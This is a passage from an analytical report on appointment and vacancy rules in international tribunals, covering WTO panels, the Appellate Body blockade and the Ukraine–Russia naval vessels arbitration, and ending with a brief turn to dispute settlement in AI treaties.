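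Respondents commonly use their one objection to a panel request. The WTO established a panel on Indian incentives for batteries and electric vehicles in February 2026, at China's second request (SUFE, *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, 2026). That July, the EU objected when Russia asked for a panel on the EU's carbon border charge (EU, 2026). In *Trade Justice Delayed Is Trade Justice Denied* (2019), James Bacchus, a former Appellate Body member, and Simon Lester recommend abolishing the objection, which they see as a leftover from the GATT that delays cases by several weeks and does little to help the parties settle.

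The table applies the rules to a complaint by state A against state B.

| Step | Time allowed | What B can do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days from A's request | ignore the request, but A may then ask for a panel after 10 days |
| First meeting on the panel | at least 10 days' notice | object |
| Second meeting | within 15 days, if A asks for a special meeting | nothing, unless A also opposes the panel |
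| Talks on the three panelists | 20 days | reject names |
| Appointment by the Director-General | 10 days from either side's request | give its views |

If A acts as soon as it can, it should have a panel within 15 + 20 + 10 = 45 days of B's objection.

Neither side appoints its own panelist, so B has no seat to leave empty. The WTO's staff, the Secretariat, propose names for all three places. Citizens of the two parties or of third parties (other members that join the case because they have an interest in it) can serve only if the two parties agree.

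The parties may oppose a proposed name only for "compelling reasons", but nobody enforces this. Johannesson and Mavroidis report that governments routinely reject the Secretariat's proposals and that no ruling has ever defined a compelling reason. Rejecting every name does not block a WTO panel, because the Director-General can then appoint the panelists, whereas under NAFTA the same conduct could end the case.

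The Secretariat also keeps a list of possible panelists, and new names need the Dispute Settlement Body's approval. The list differs from NAFTA's roster because the Secretariat and the Director-General can choose people who are not on it. A government therefore could not block appointments by refusing to approve new names.

### How often the Director-General appoints, and how long it takes

In Johannesson and Mavroidis's data on disputes begun between 1995 and mid-2016, the Director-General made appointments to 172 of the 257 panels (67%), and the parties filled the other 85 by agreement. The share of panels with such appointments was still above two-thirds in 2022. Like the ITLOS President's power to appoint, the Director-General's was meant for deadlocks but has become the normal way to form a tribunal.

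Selecting panelists usually takes longer than the rules suggest. The average was 30 days in 1996 and 67 days in 2001. In South Korea's complaint about American duties on washing machines, it took 149 days, based on Bacchus and Lester's figures of 779 days from the panel's establishment to the publication of its report and 630 days from its composition.

B's resistance alone cannot explain a delay of that length, since A can ask the Director-General to appoint the panel after 20 days. Bacchus and Lester say that complainants are sometimes reluctant to press ahead, but that the usual cause is difficulty agreeing on panelists. Complainants evidently prefer panelists they have helped to choose, and keep negotiating long after the 20 days have passed. This delay is also small compared with the rest of the case. Panels took an average of 15 months from establishment to report, rather than the six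 envisaged in the rules.

Complainants won an average of 65% of their claims before panels that the Director-General had helped to form, compared with 52% before panels chosen entirely by agreement between the parties. This doesn't show that the Director-General favours complainants, because respondents with weak cases have more reason to delay the case by rejecting proposed panelists. That would produce the same gap even if both methods yielded identical panelists.

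The ban on citizens of the parties and third parties also affects who serves. New Zealanders filled 70 of the 771 panel seats and Swiss citizens 62, but Americans filled only 18. The United States is a party or third party in so many disputes that its citizens are rarely eligible.

### The Secretariat's influence

When the parties do not choose the panelists, the officials who do have more power. Pauwelyn and Pelc, in *Who Guards the “Guardians of the System”?*, argue that this power extends well beyond appointments. Senior lawyers in the Secretariat propose panelists and advise the Director-General on whom to appoint. Their divisions then assist the same panelists during the case, and a division's director must approve any claim for extra days of work. A panelist who hopes to be appointed again therefore has a reason not to antagonize the staff.

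Before the panelists first meet, the staff also write an "issues paper" that summarises the arguments and identifies what the panel has to decide. They attend the private deliberations and usually write the first draft of the ruling. The Secretariat's guidance to panelists allows 34.5 days of paid work for an entire case, including three to five days for reviewing drafts and none for writing them. Pauwelyn and Pelc compared the language of panel reports with other writing by the staff and panelists, and found that the staff's style was more evident in the reports than the panelists' was.

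Thomas Cottier, who has sat on many panels, sees "absolutely nothing wrong" with the Secretariat's role. He considers the Secretariat's professionalism and institutional memory the system's main strength, since three part-time panelists cannot be solely responsible for a report. Pieter Jan Kuijper, a former director of the Secretariat's legal division, said in response to an earlier version of the research that people already knew the staff wrote large parts of the reports, but he welcomed the confirmation.

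Neither reply disputes the facts. Pauwelyn and Pelc accept that drafting a ruling is different from deciding a case, that panelists can revise the draft and must approve it, and that governments have hardly ever complained about the staff. Their strongest argument concerns reappointment. Of the 279 people who had served on panels by 2016, 160 had served more than once, so panelists could realistically hope to be appointed again. Pauwelyn and Pelc suggest term limits for staff and more openness about what the staff do.

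*Panelists, Arbitrators, Judges*, a reply to an earlier article by Pauwelyn, calls the profile and selection of panelists one of the most criticised features of WTO dispute settlement. But a government that objects to the Secretariat's influence can still expect a complete panel. Mexico did not get one under NAFTA.

### Why one member could stop the Appellate Body

The WTO's founders added a second level, the Appellate Body, to review panels' legal findings. It had seven members with four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them heard each appeal. Like the judges of other standing courts, they were already in office when a dispute began.

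The Appellate Body could be blocked because the Dispute Settlement Body appointed its members by ordinary consensus. A committee of the Director-General and the chairs of the main WTO bodies proposed the candidates. The negotiators had replaced consensus at every stage where a respondent might want to stop a particular case, but they kept it for Appellate Body appointments.

| Decision | Rule | Can one member block it? |
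|---|---|---|
| Establish a panel | negative consensus | no, it can only delay it until the second meeting |
| Choose the panelists | agreement, then the Director-General | no |
| Adopt a panel report | negative consensus, unless a party appeals | not while appeals work |
| Adopt an Appellate Body report | negative consensus | no |
| Appoint Appellate Body members | consensus | yes |

The United States used this veto in 2016 to block a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, according to *Arbitrators Selected in DSU Article 25 Arbitration Appeal* (2022), a post on a trade law blog. WTO members still appointed two people that November. Since 2017 the United States has refused all new appointments, under presidents of both parties. As the remaining terms ran out, the body fell below the three members it needed to hear an appeal in December 2019, and the last member's term ended in 2020.

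The United States says the Appellate Body broke its mandate. At the November 2026 meeting, the United States repeated that the body had created rights and obligations that governments never agreed to, and referred to a list of 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 that it had presented the month before. It said these breaches had harmed the United States and other members and that nobody had acted to stop them. St. James, in *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*, mentions rulings against American cotton subsidies and export credit guarantees among the grievances.

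Parts of this complaint are well founded. Under the WTO's rules, rulings cannot add to or diminish members' rights and obligations, so the United States is applying the agreed standard even if others dispute its examples. The rules also limit an appeal to 90 days. The first ten appeals took 57 to 114 days, but ten that began in 2015 or later, before the crisis, took 117 to 170. Pauwelyn and Pelc add that the staff's influence encouraged longer proceedings, wider rulings and more reliance on precedent, all of which the United States and other members had criticised.

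Washington also had few other ways to correct a ruling it thought wrong. Under the negative consensus rule, adoption was automatic, because rejecting a report required a consensus that the winning side would never join. Members can adopt an official interpretation of the agreements, but one government cannot do that alone. The only step Washington could block by itself was the appointment of Appellate Body members.

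In November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO begin filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. It said that members have a duty to fill vacancies as they arise and that talks on reform are no reason to stop. The United States replied that it could not accept a fully working Appellate Body while those talks continued. If it gave way first, it would lose most of its leverage over the reform. But a member that can block appointments until it is satisfied with the rules can also keep the Appellate Body closed indefinitely.

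Comerma (2026), in *Litigating Rivalry*, finds three competing explanations for the blockade in the literature: overreach by the Appellate Body, failures in how the WTO governs itself, and the decline of the political bargain behind the trade system. A narrower mandate might satisfy Washington if the first explanation is right, but no redrafting would be enough if the third is. The blockade has lasted through several administrations and years of reform talks, which fits the third explanation better, although members have never tested the first by putting a narrower mandate into force. Comerma also counts 165 WTO complaints against the United States up to September 2025, more than against the EU, China and Russia combined. The United States is therefore the member most exposed to adverse rulings, though it has also been a frequent complainant.

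### Appeals into the void

The loss of the Appellate Body gave respondents a new way to block the adoption of panel reports. Under WTO rules, a panel report becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it, which it must do within 60 days of the report's circulation unless a party appeals. An appeal suspends adoption until the Appellate Body rules. Since there is no Appellate Body, the suspension never ends. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void".

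The complainant then has a reasoned decision in its favour but no binding ruling, and without one it cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate. Under the old GATT practice, a respondent could let a panel finish and then withhold consent to its report. A respondent can now get the same result by filing a notice of appeal, without voting against the report.

Falls counted 14 such appeals by June 2022, and an encyclopedia entry, *Appellate Body*, lists 32 by April 2025. The United States filed another in 2026, bringing the total to at least 33. On 30 January, a panel had found that the Inflation Reduction Act's extra tax credits for using American-made content broke three WTO agreements, a ruling discussed in *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026). *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States appealed on 24 February, the day it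 blocked new appointments for the 95th time.

Other governments also block rulings by appealing to the closed Appellate Body. Indonesia appealed against a ruling on its restrictions on raw materials after the EU had repeatedly invited it to agree to a substitute for the Appellate Body. An EU (2026) statement described the appeal as "de facto blocking the final and binding resolution" of the dispute. Indonesia had no part in closing the Appellate Body, but it benefited from the closure as much as the United States did.

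Governments still bring cases. They began 13 disputes in 2025, up from 10 in 2024, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). They also began 13 in 2015, before the blockade, but the number varies so much from year to year that the match may be chance. A report that the loser can still appeal may also help the parties to settle. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked the Dispute Settlement Body to delay considering a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles, because they are still negotiating. But the losing side can threaten to appeal into the void, which strengthens its position in such talks.

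In October 2026, members also discussed making panel reports final as a solution. Without a right of appeal, governments could no longer block a report by appealing to a body that has no members, and no Appellate Body members would need to be appointed. However, nobody could correct a panel's legal mistakes, and the change would need the agreement of the governments that now benefit from being able to block reports.

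### The interim appeal arrangement

Some members have created a substitute that does not need American consent. Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules allows two parties to agree to send a dispute to arbitration. In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and others used it to set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Participants promise in advance that any appeal in a dispute between them will go to arbitrators instead of the empty Appellate Body.

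Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal. They are selected by the same rotation method that the Appellate Body used to assign its members to cases, and the WTO Director-General tells the parties who they are. Since neither party chooses the arbitrators, a respondent cannot delay the appeal by refusing to appoint one. The arrangement also provides for legal staff entirely separate from the Secretariat divisions that assist panels, so the people who helped write a panel's ruling do not help review it.

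Falls counted 25 participants in the arrangement in June 2022, counting the EU as one. Japan, the Philippines, Malaysia, Paraguay and the United Kingdom had joined by mid-2025, bringing the total to 30, or 57 WTO members if each EU state is counted separately. The EU (2026) reported that the participants issued a ministerial statement at Yaoundé in March 2026 welcoming new members and encouraging others to join. The United States is the most important WTO member outside the arrangement. India and South Korea were also outside it in 2022.

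Few appeals have gone to arbitration. In 2022 the EU and Türkiye, which was not in the MPIA, made a similar agreement for a single dispute over medicines. They drew three arbitrators at random from a list they had both approved. One was Chang, whose second term the United States had blocked six years earlier, and the other two came from the MPIA's pool. The first award under the MPIA followed that December, in a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries. A second came in July 2025, when arbitrators ruled on Chinese court orders that restricted patent lawsuits abroad.

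The small number understates the arrangement's effect, because a participant that loses before a panel knows it cannot appeal into the void and may decide not to appeal at all. But Comerma cites the trade lawyer Henry Gao's judgement that the MPIA is not a full substitute for a restored Appellate Body. It binds only governments that have joined, and a government that wants to keep the option of blocking will stay out. Brazil has joined but the United States has not, so if Brazil wins its new case before a panel, the United States can still appeal into the void.

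### Moving the veto to the election

When appointments to a standing court require every government's consent, any one government can block the court by vetoing them. This takes longer than vetoing a single case, but it does more damage. Under the GATT, the United States could have blocked one complainant at a time. By refusing appointments to the Appellate Body, it closed appeals for every WTO member, including those with no dispute against it.

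Appellate Body members serve four-year terms, so one government that blocks every new appointment can empty a full bench within four years. This gives other governments time to prepare, yet the MPIA's founders finished it only after the Appellate Body had stopped hearing appeals. The objecting government can also block appointments when it has no case of its own to defend, which lets it present its refusal as a matter of principle.

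The ICJ and ITLOS avoid this kind of blockage by not requiring consensus to elect judges. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council elect the ICJ's judges. A candidate needs an absolute majority in each, and the Council's permanent members have no veto in that vote. If the two bodies remain deadlocked over a seat, the ICJ's Statute eventually lets the judges already elected choose from the candidates who have received votes. ITLOS judges need the support of two-thirds of the states voting. In both courts, judges whose terms have ended stay in office until someone replaces them, so a late election does not leave a seat empty.

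The Appellate Body had a weaker version of that last protection. Under working procedures it wrote itself, departing members could finish appeals they had already begun but could not take new ones. The United States objected even to this, arguing that only the WTO's members could decide who served. A rule that keeps judges in office is therefore less open to challenge if it is in the treaty than if it is in procedures the judges write.

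When judges are elected by majority, a powerful government that loses the vote may ignore the court or leave the treaty. Consensus gives that government some responsibility for every judge. This may be why trade negotiators kept consensus for the Appellate Body. It worked in quieter years, but it depended on no member becoming dissatisfied enough to use its veto. Governments at UNCITRAL, which have been drafting a statute for a standing tribunal for investment disputes, face the same choice between securing broad consent to the judges and preventing a single government from blocking appointments until no judges remain.

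Three weeks before the Appellate Body stopped working, Bacchus and Lester suggested that full-time chairs from a standing body should lead WTO panels, because experienced chairs would work faster. They are probably right about speed, but a single member could then block panels as well as the Appellate Body if the Dispute Settlement Body had to appoint the chairs by consensus and no panel could sit without one.

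## Vacancies, challenges and resignations during a case

The Appellate Body stopped functioning because one government would not let the others replace members whose terms had ended. A tribunal formed for a single case can also lose members, which may give the respondent a second chance to block it.

A government can press its own appointee to resign, or it can challenge the neutral members for bias, sometimes with good reason. Vacancies also arise from death or illness, which a government cannot control. In Ukraine's case against Russia over three naval vessels, six arbitrators left between March 2023 and May 2026. The tribunal continued, but it held the hearing on the main claims two and a half years later than planned.

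### Three ways to repair a tribunal

A treaty can require the parties to fill an empty seat the same way they first filled it, as Article 3(f) of Annex VII to the law of the sea convention does: "Any vacancy shall be filled in the manner prescribed for the initial appointment." If state B's arbitrator leaves, B chooses a replacement, or the ITLOS President does if B does not. If the usual periods run from the vacancy, the limits are again 74 days for B's own seat and 104 for a neutral one.

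This rule is weak because B regains its right to appoint with each vacancy. B could name someone on day 30, that person could resign a month later, and B could begin again. Article 3(f) does not limit how often this can happen.

Under other rules, a party can lose the right to choose a replacement. Under the ICSID Convention, if a party's appointee resigns without the consent of the other arbitrators, the chairman of ICSID's council fills the seat. The UNCITRAL rules let the appointing authority take away the party's right in exceptional circumstances. B then gains nothing by staging a resignation, but someone has to judge whether it was staged.

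The remaining arbitrators can also finish the case as a truncated tribunal. The UNCITRAL rules allow this after the hearings have closed, if the appointing authority agrees. When an arbitrator stops taking part, the PCA rules let the others decide whether to continue. Under Article 8 of Annex VII, a tribunal can still decide if fewer than half its members are absent, and the president has a casting vote in a tie. It is less clear whether Article 8 covers a vacant seat.

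### Schwebel's case for truncated tribunals

A treaty can also rule out a truncated tribunal. The Jay Treaty commission on debts that Americans owed to British creditors could act only if at least one commissioner from each side was present. Its work stopped when the American commissioners walked out in 1799, and the two governments settled the claims for a lump sum in 1802.

Most treaties don't cover whether a tribunal can continue after an arbitrator withdraws without its approval. Stephen Schwebel, an American judge at the ICJ and later its President, argued in *International Arbitration: Three Salient Problems* (1987) that the remaining arbitrators may then continue. He reasoned that a state that agrees to arbitrate also agrees not to wreck the arbitration, so such a withdrawal is a wrong, and a government cannot use that wrong to escape a ruling. Judge Read relied on the same principle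 in 1950, but Schwebel applied it to tribunals that had already formed.

One precedent for his view is a commission on American claims against Germany from the First World War. The German member withdrew in 1939, when the commission was about to decide whether Germany was responsible for wartime sabotage in New Jersey. The umpire and the American member continued without him and ruled against Germany. The umpire was also American, which helps explain why a respondent might refuse to accept such a ruling.

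The main objection to a tribunal continuing without one of its members is that the parties consented to a tribunal of a particular size. Switzerland's highest court accepted this argument in a commercial case in 1991. It annulled an award that two arbitrators had made without the third, because neither the parties nor the applicable rules had authorised them to continue.

Schwebel's argument also depends on why the arbitrator left. If B told its appointee to go, B can hardly complain about having no appointee in the deliberations. But if the appointee fell ill, B loses the member it was promised through no fault of its own. The remaining arbitrators would have to decide which had happened, perhaps with little evidence.

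A vacancy's effect on the vote depends on which seat is empty. Suppose again that each party's appointee always backs that party, and that a decision needs three of the original five votes. If B's appointee leaves, A still needs two of the three neutral members. If one neutral member leaves, A needs both of the others. If two neutral members leave, all three remaining arbitrators must agree, so B's appointee can block any ruling against B. A truncated tribunal therefore works well when B withdraws its own arbitrator, but poorly when neutral seats are empty.

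### Croatia and Slovenia

In 2009 Croatia and Slovenia agreed to send their border dispute to five arbitrators, with each state appointing one. If a state failed to appoint its arbitrator in time, the tribunal's president would appoint that arbitrator. The same procedure applied to vacancies.

In July 2015, after the hearings had ended, newspapers published recordings of Slovenia's appointee, Jernej Sekolec, discussing the confidential deliberations with an official who represented Slovenia in the case. Sekolec resigned. Croatia announced that it was ending the arbitration, and its appointee, Budislav Vukas, resigned too. Slovenia then appointed Ronny Abraham, the President of the ICJ at the time, but he stepped down within a week.

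Croatia named no replacement, and Slovenia chose to leave its seat to the tribunal's president, Gilbert Guillaume. In September 2015 he appointed two lawyers, one Norwegian and one Swiss, so neither state had a member of its own choosing. In June 2016 the new tribunal ruled that Slovenia had broken the arbitration agreement, but that the agreement was still in force. A fair decision was still possible despite the breach, since the tribunal had new members and could reopen any question the leak might have affected. A year later it issued its final award, which Croatia rejected.

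Croatia, the wronged party, withdrew from the case. A rule for filling vacant seats allowed the case to continue, but it could not restore Croatia's trust in the tribunal.

### Russia's challenge to two neutral members

In November 2018 Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels and detained their 24 crew members, as Ukrinform's *Захоплення Росією українських кораблів у 2018 році* (2026) recounts. Ukraine served its notice under Annex VII on 1 April 2019. It appointed Christopher Greenwood of Britain, and Russia appointed Vladimir Golitsyn. On 8 July, 98 days after the notice, the ITLOS President filled the three neutral seats with Donald McRae of Canada, who presided, Rüdiger Wolfrum of Germany and Gudmundur Eiriksson of Iceland.

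The first vacancy caused no dispute. Golitsyn died in March 2023, and Russia chose Alexander Vylegzhanin to replace him. Russia took 65 days instead of 30, but the other arbitrators did not object, because they thought it better for Russia to make its own choice.

On 24 November 2023, Russia challenged McRae and Wolfrum for bias. Both belonged to the Institute of International Law, an association of scholars and practitioners. In March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they had voted for the institute's declaration on Russian aggression. Annex VII has no procedure for challenges, so the three unchallenged arbitrators wrote one and decided the challenges.

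On 6 March 2024 they upheld the challenges by two votes to one. Eiriksson and Vylegzhanin voted in favour, and Greenwood dissented. McRae and Wolfrum resigned the same day.

Russia's challenges to two neutral members at once had left the five-seat tribunal with only the two party appointees and one neutral member, Eiriksson. Eiriksson's vote decided every contested question until the ITLOS President filled the empty seats. Eiriksson sided with Russia's appointee on the challenges and with Ukraine's on the disputes that followed. Because a neutral member had accepted the challenges, Ukraine could not easily dismiss them as a delaying tactic.

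### Russia's argument that no rule applied

The tribunal had reserved the week of 27 May 2024 for a hearing on the merits. On 2 May it postponed the hearing, after both governments said the tribunal should first have all five members again. But the governments soon disagreed about how to replace McRae and Wolfrum.

The Russian Federation (2025) later set out its argument in full. Under Annex VII, a party can ask the ITLOS President to fill a neutral seat only after the parties have failed to agree for 60 days, counted from the respondent's receipt of the original notice, which in this case was on 1 April 2019. The tribunal's rules of procedure allowed a new 60-day period after an arbitrator's "withdrawal, incapacity or death", but did not mention removal for bias. In Russia's view, no new period had therefore begun, the President had no power to act, and the arbitrators had to write a special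 procedure.

Russia supported this with a good comparison to an earlier Annex VII case, between Mauritius and Britain, in which the rules of procedure expressly covered vacancies that followed a successful challenge. Russia asked why that tribunal had written such a rule if Article 3(f) already dealt with those vacancies.

Ukraine replied that McRae and Wolfrum had resigned, and that resignation counted as withdrawal. It argued that even if resignation did not count, the tribunal's rules also required the tribunal to follow Annex VII, whose Article 3(f) covers "any vacancy".

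Once Russia had promised not to rely on the two-week limit for asking the President, the governments kept negotiating, and by 30 May they had agreed on criteria for the new arbitrators. Candidates did not have to be on the UN list, for example, but they must not have voted for the institute's declaration. The governments could not agree on how to choose the arbitrators. Vylegzhanin's first *Dissenting Opinion* in the case describes the options as a "double blind" exchange of lists and an "open list".

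On 8 July Ukraine asked the ITLOS President, Tomas Heidar, to make the appointments. Russia asked the three remaining arbitrators to rule on the procedure and asked Heidar to dismiss Ukraine's request. On 18 July the arbitrators refused to rule, by two votes to one.

Vylegzhanin would have given the governments a final deadline to agree on the two replacements. If they missed it, each would have appointed one, an idea he based on the Hague Convention of 1907. Russia's argument would therefore not necessarily have left the seats empty. But his plan would have replaced two neutral members with party appointees, leaving Eiriksson as the only neutral member.

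### The ITLOS President's appointments

Heidar had to appoint within 30 days of receiving the request, which meant by 8 August. He invited both governments to Hamburg on 30 July. Russia replied that the consultations had no legal basis and that its delegation could not get visas in time. It offered instead to discuss a way forward on 8 August, the last day of Heidar's time limit, or on 9 or 10 August.

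Heidar then consulted both sides by letter, asking each for up to ten names from the UN list and later for up to ten others. Russia declined to suggest anyone from the list or comment on it. ITLOS's *Two Arbitrators and President Appointed in the Arbitral Proceedings Instituted by Ukraine* (2024) records that on 8 August James Kateka of Tanzania and Joanna Mossop of New Zealand joined the tribunal, and Eiriksson became its president. Russia suspended its participation the next day.

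Mossop withdrew after five days. According to the Russian Federation, she had realised that she had supported a statement condemning Russia's military operations, similar to the declaration over which McRae and Wolfrum had lost their seats. If so, an earlier check for conflicts could have prevented another vacancy.

Ukraine asked Heidar for a replacement the day after Mossop left, but he refused to act until the governments had 60 days to agree on one. Ukraine (2024) reports that Russia's lawyers acknowledged Ukraine's approach on 28 August but never replied further. Ukraine asked Heidar again on 14 October, and two weeks later he appointed Kathy-Ann Brown of Jamaica. By waiting, Heidar showed that he did not claim a power to appoint whenever a seat was empty.

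Russia also challenged Kateka, who belonged to the same institute as McRae and Wolfrum. He had abstained in the vote on the declaration, but Russia argued that his written comments accepted most of its substance. Russia also objected to his reposting a social media message about the Kremlin's "acts of aggression".

In his reply, reproduced in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on Challenge* (2025), Kateka said he had proposed deleting the word "aggression" from the declaration. He also pointed out that Russia had quoted him in its 2023 challenge as a member who found the language too harsh.

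Eiriksson, Greenwood and Vylegzhanin also decided this challenge and rejected it in April 2025, with Vylegzhanin dissenting on the declaration and the repost. All three dismissed Russia's further objection that Kateka had sat on ITLOS in 2019, when it ordered Russia to release the ships and crew. Russia called the result inconsistent with the 2024 decision. Abstaining is meaningfully different from voting in favour, but the repost makes the question closer.

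### The decision of 29 July 2025

Once it had five members again, the tribunal voted four to one to reject Russia's claim that Heidar's appointments were invalid, with Vylegzhanin dissenting. The decision, published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, deals with three legal questions.

**Can a tribunal rule on its own composition?** Article 288(4) of the convention lets a tribunal settle disputes about its own jurisdiction, a principle known as *compétence-compétence*. The arbitrators reasoned that an improperly formed tribunal would have no jurisdiction, so they could also rule on the tribunal's composition. They traced the principle to the Hague Convention of 1899 and cited Friedrich Martens, a Russian jurist who helped shape that treaty.

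The arbitrators did not accept Ukraine's argument that the ITLOS President had the power to determine the limits of his own authority and that they therefore had nothing to review. If they had, no one could have corrected a President who appointed a national of one of the parties.

**Does Article 3(f) cover a seat left empty by a successful challenge?** The arbitrators relied on *effet utile*, the rule that a treaty should be interpreted so that its words have a practical effect. On Russia's reading, the President could fill an empty neutral seat only if it fell vacant within 60 days of the start of the case. That would make Article 3(f) almost useless, since most vacancies occur later. The arbitrators also cited the standard commentary on the convention, which describes Annex VII as a system "without any loopholes".

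Russia answered that its reading left no loophole, because the remaining arbitrators could write a procedure. They could do so only if enough of them remained and could agree on one. If three of the five had left together, the remaining two might have been Ukraine's and Russia's appointees, one party appointee and one neutral member, or two neutral members. Either government could have disputed the authority of two neutral members to act for the whole tribunal.

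Vylegzhanin argued in 2024 that the tribunal's rules of procedure were more specific than Annex VII and therefore prevailed over it. But a specific rule normally displaces a general one only where the two conflict, and the tribunal's rules did not mention removal.

Russia had a better point about the 60-day period. The arbitrators never decided what event starts it after a removal, calling the question moot, so their decision won't help the next tribunal that faces it. They had some reason to call it moot, because the period had ended on either side's count when Ukraine wrote to Heidar on 8 July. Ukraine counted from the resignations on 6 March 2024, while Russia had said in May that, if the rule applied at all, the period should start no earlier than 6 May.

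The Russian Federation also read the decision as letting the President replace his own earlier appointees immediately, without any attempt at agreement. Some of the wording supports that reading, because the arbitrators described the required procedure as the one in Article 3(e), on the President's appointments. Heidar's refusal to replace Mossop before 60 days had passed is evidence against it.

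**How closely may a tribunal review the appointing authority?** The arbitrators held that they could decide for themselves whether Article 3 applied, because that was a legal condition. How Heidar had consulted the parties was a matter of judgement, so they would intervene only if he had made a manifest error or broken a mandatory requirement.

Annex VII requires consultation but not a meeting. Earlier Presidents had consulted by letter when China and Russia boycotted cases against them. The arbitrators counted at least 12 communications between Heidar and Russia and found no error. They added that Russia's mistaken view of Article 3 did not excuse its refusal to take part in consultations.

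### The dissent

In his *Dissenting Opinion* to the July 2025 decision, Vylegzhanin argued that an appointing authority's role is only administrative, so Heidar could choose whom to appoint but could not decide a legal dispute about whether Article 3 applied. He said that Heidar had in effect ruled for Ukraine by making the appointments, and had given no reasons for dismissing Russia's objections.

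If an appointing authority had to stop whenever a party disputed its power, a respondent could block a tribunal just by sending a letter of objection. Any official in Heidar's position has to take a provisional view of the rules before acting, and the arbitrators can correct a mistake afterwards.

The complaint about reasons is harder to dismiss. In their July 2024 order, the arbitrators said that Article 3(e) was the way to fill the seats, but also that it was not for them to comment on how Heidar should respond. Heidar quoted the first statement and said he was obliged to act. A year later, the arbitrators explained that their order had not ruled on the interpretation of Annex VII. Russia therefore waited until July 2025 for a full answer to an objection it first raised in April 2024. The three remaining arbitrators could have given that answer before Heidar appointed anyone.

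Vylegzhanin also believed that when governments negotiated the convention, "consultations" meant meetings in person. He quoted a passage from the standard commentary suggesting that the President cannot proceed if a defaulting party objects or stays silent. By his own account, that passage concerns disagreements over extending time limits. If it applied generally, it would defeat Article 3, which exists to deal with respondents that object or stay silent.

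He had a stronger case when he objected that Heidar had not rescheduled the Hamburg meeting at Russia's request. Russia was still taking part in the case in July 2024, and Presidents had usually met the parties when both were participating, as one had in this case in 2019. A video meeting might have satisfied everyone. The arbitrators had planned an online consultation with both governments that month.

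### New members voting on their own appointments

Russia asked that only the three members whose seats were not in dispute decide its objection, while Ukraine asked that all five decide it. Kateka and Brown, whose seats were in dispute, took part, and both voted that their own appointments were valid.

Russia called this untenable and pointed out that McRae and Wolfrum had not taken part in decisions while under challenge. Kateka had not voted on the challenge to himself either. The decision records Russia's request but does not explain why the arbitrators refused it.

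A reasonable explanation is that colleagues can decide a challenge for bias, which concerns one person, while an objection to how a tribunal was formed can cover nearly every seat. If China had objected to all four of the ITLOS President's appointments in the South China Sea case, a rule excluding those members would have left only the Philippines' appointee to decide. Tribunals also judge their own right to exist, to some extent, whenever they rule on their own jurisdiction.

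But that difficulty did not arise here, because three members with undisputed seats were available. Without Kateka and Brown, the vote would have been two to one instead of four to one, with the same result. By including them, the tribunal gave Russia strong grounds to complain of unfairness and gained very little.

### Russia's withdrawal

On 21 August 2025 Russia withdrew from the case. In its letter, it repeated the arguments above and added that, before deciding the objection, the tribunal had published Ukraine's submission in full but Russia's only with cuts. Russia said it would treat any later order or award as void.

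Russia also complained that all the ITLOS Presidents' appointees either came from Western or West-aligned states or had supported statements against Russia. It counted Jamaica as West-aligned, which is a loose use of the term.

Russia's arbitrator, Vylegzhanin, stayed on the tribunal after Russia withdrew, until he left for health reasons on 20 December 2025. Russia did not appoint a replacement within 30 days, and Ukraine wrote to Heidar on 20 January 2026. Heidar appointed Nguyen Hong Thao of Viet Nam on 6 February, as ITLOS reported.

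Nguyen withdrew less than four months later, citing the demands of the case and personal reasons. Russia again named no one. According to ITLOS, Heidar appointed Alberto Székely of Mexico to the seat on 24 July 2026. Székely had served on the tribunal in the *Arctic Sunrise* case against Russia.

Russia could have chosen a new arbitrator on both occasions without accepting that the tribunal was valid. It did not, so the tribunal now has one member whom Ukraine chose and four neutral members.

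### The time lost

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's page on the *Dispute Concerning the Detention of Ukrainian Naval Vessels and Servicemen* lists the dates each arbitrator joined and left.

| Departing arbitrator | Seat | Reason and date | Days until refilled | Who chose the successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golitsyn | Russia's | died, 26 March 2023 | 65 | Russia |
| McRae and Wolfrum | neutral | resigned after successful challenges, 6 March 2024 | 155 | ITLOS President |
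| Mossop | neutral | withdrew, 13 August 2024 | 76 | ITLOS President |
| Vylegzhanin | Russia's | health, 20 December 2025 | 48 | ITLOS President |
| Nguyen | Russia's | demands of the case and personal reasons, 30 May 2026 | 55 | ITLOS President |

The tribunal was incomplete for 399 days in all. The two vacancies that Russia ignored were the shortest, and the longest followed its successful challenges, when it was still negotiating and had a legal argument to make.

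According to Ukrinform, the hearing on the merits opened on 30 November 2026, 30 months after the week the tribunal had first reserved for it. Refilling the neutral seats took about five of those months, and Russia's objections and its challenge to Kateka took nine more. The remaining 16 months followed the July 2025 decision. Russia's own seat was empty for just over three of them, so vacancies explain only part of that period.

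Other factors might also have delayed the hearing, since the original date was only tentative. Even so, Ukraine waited more than seven and a half years from its notice to a hearing on its main claims, over twice as long as the whole South China Sea case took.

Ukraine's agent told BlackSeaNews in *Захоплення Росією українських кораблів у 2018 році* that the hearing lasted two days and was closed to the public. By early December 2026 the tribunal had not issued its final award. Annex VII allows no appeal unless the parties have agreed to one in advance, so if Russia rejects the award because of how the tribunal was formed, Ukraine cannot automatically get a second ruling on that objection.

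## Appointment rules for an AI treaty

Ukraine's case could continue after six arbitrators left because the law of the sea convention has a rule for replacing them. The main AI treaty texts don't provide for a tribunal, so they have no such rule.

Research on AI agreements has mostly focused on other problems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides such an agreement into the rules, the technical means of checking compliance, and the institutions that enforce the rules and resolve disputes. It analyses only the technical means.

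### What the existing texts provide

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the only binding treaty on AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force. The EU ratified it in May 2026, and it had 21 signatories that June (Council of Europe, 2026).

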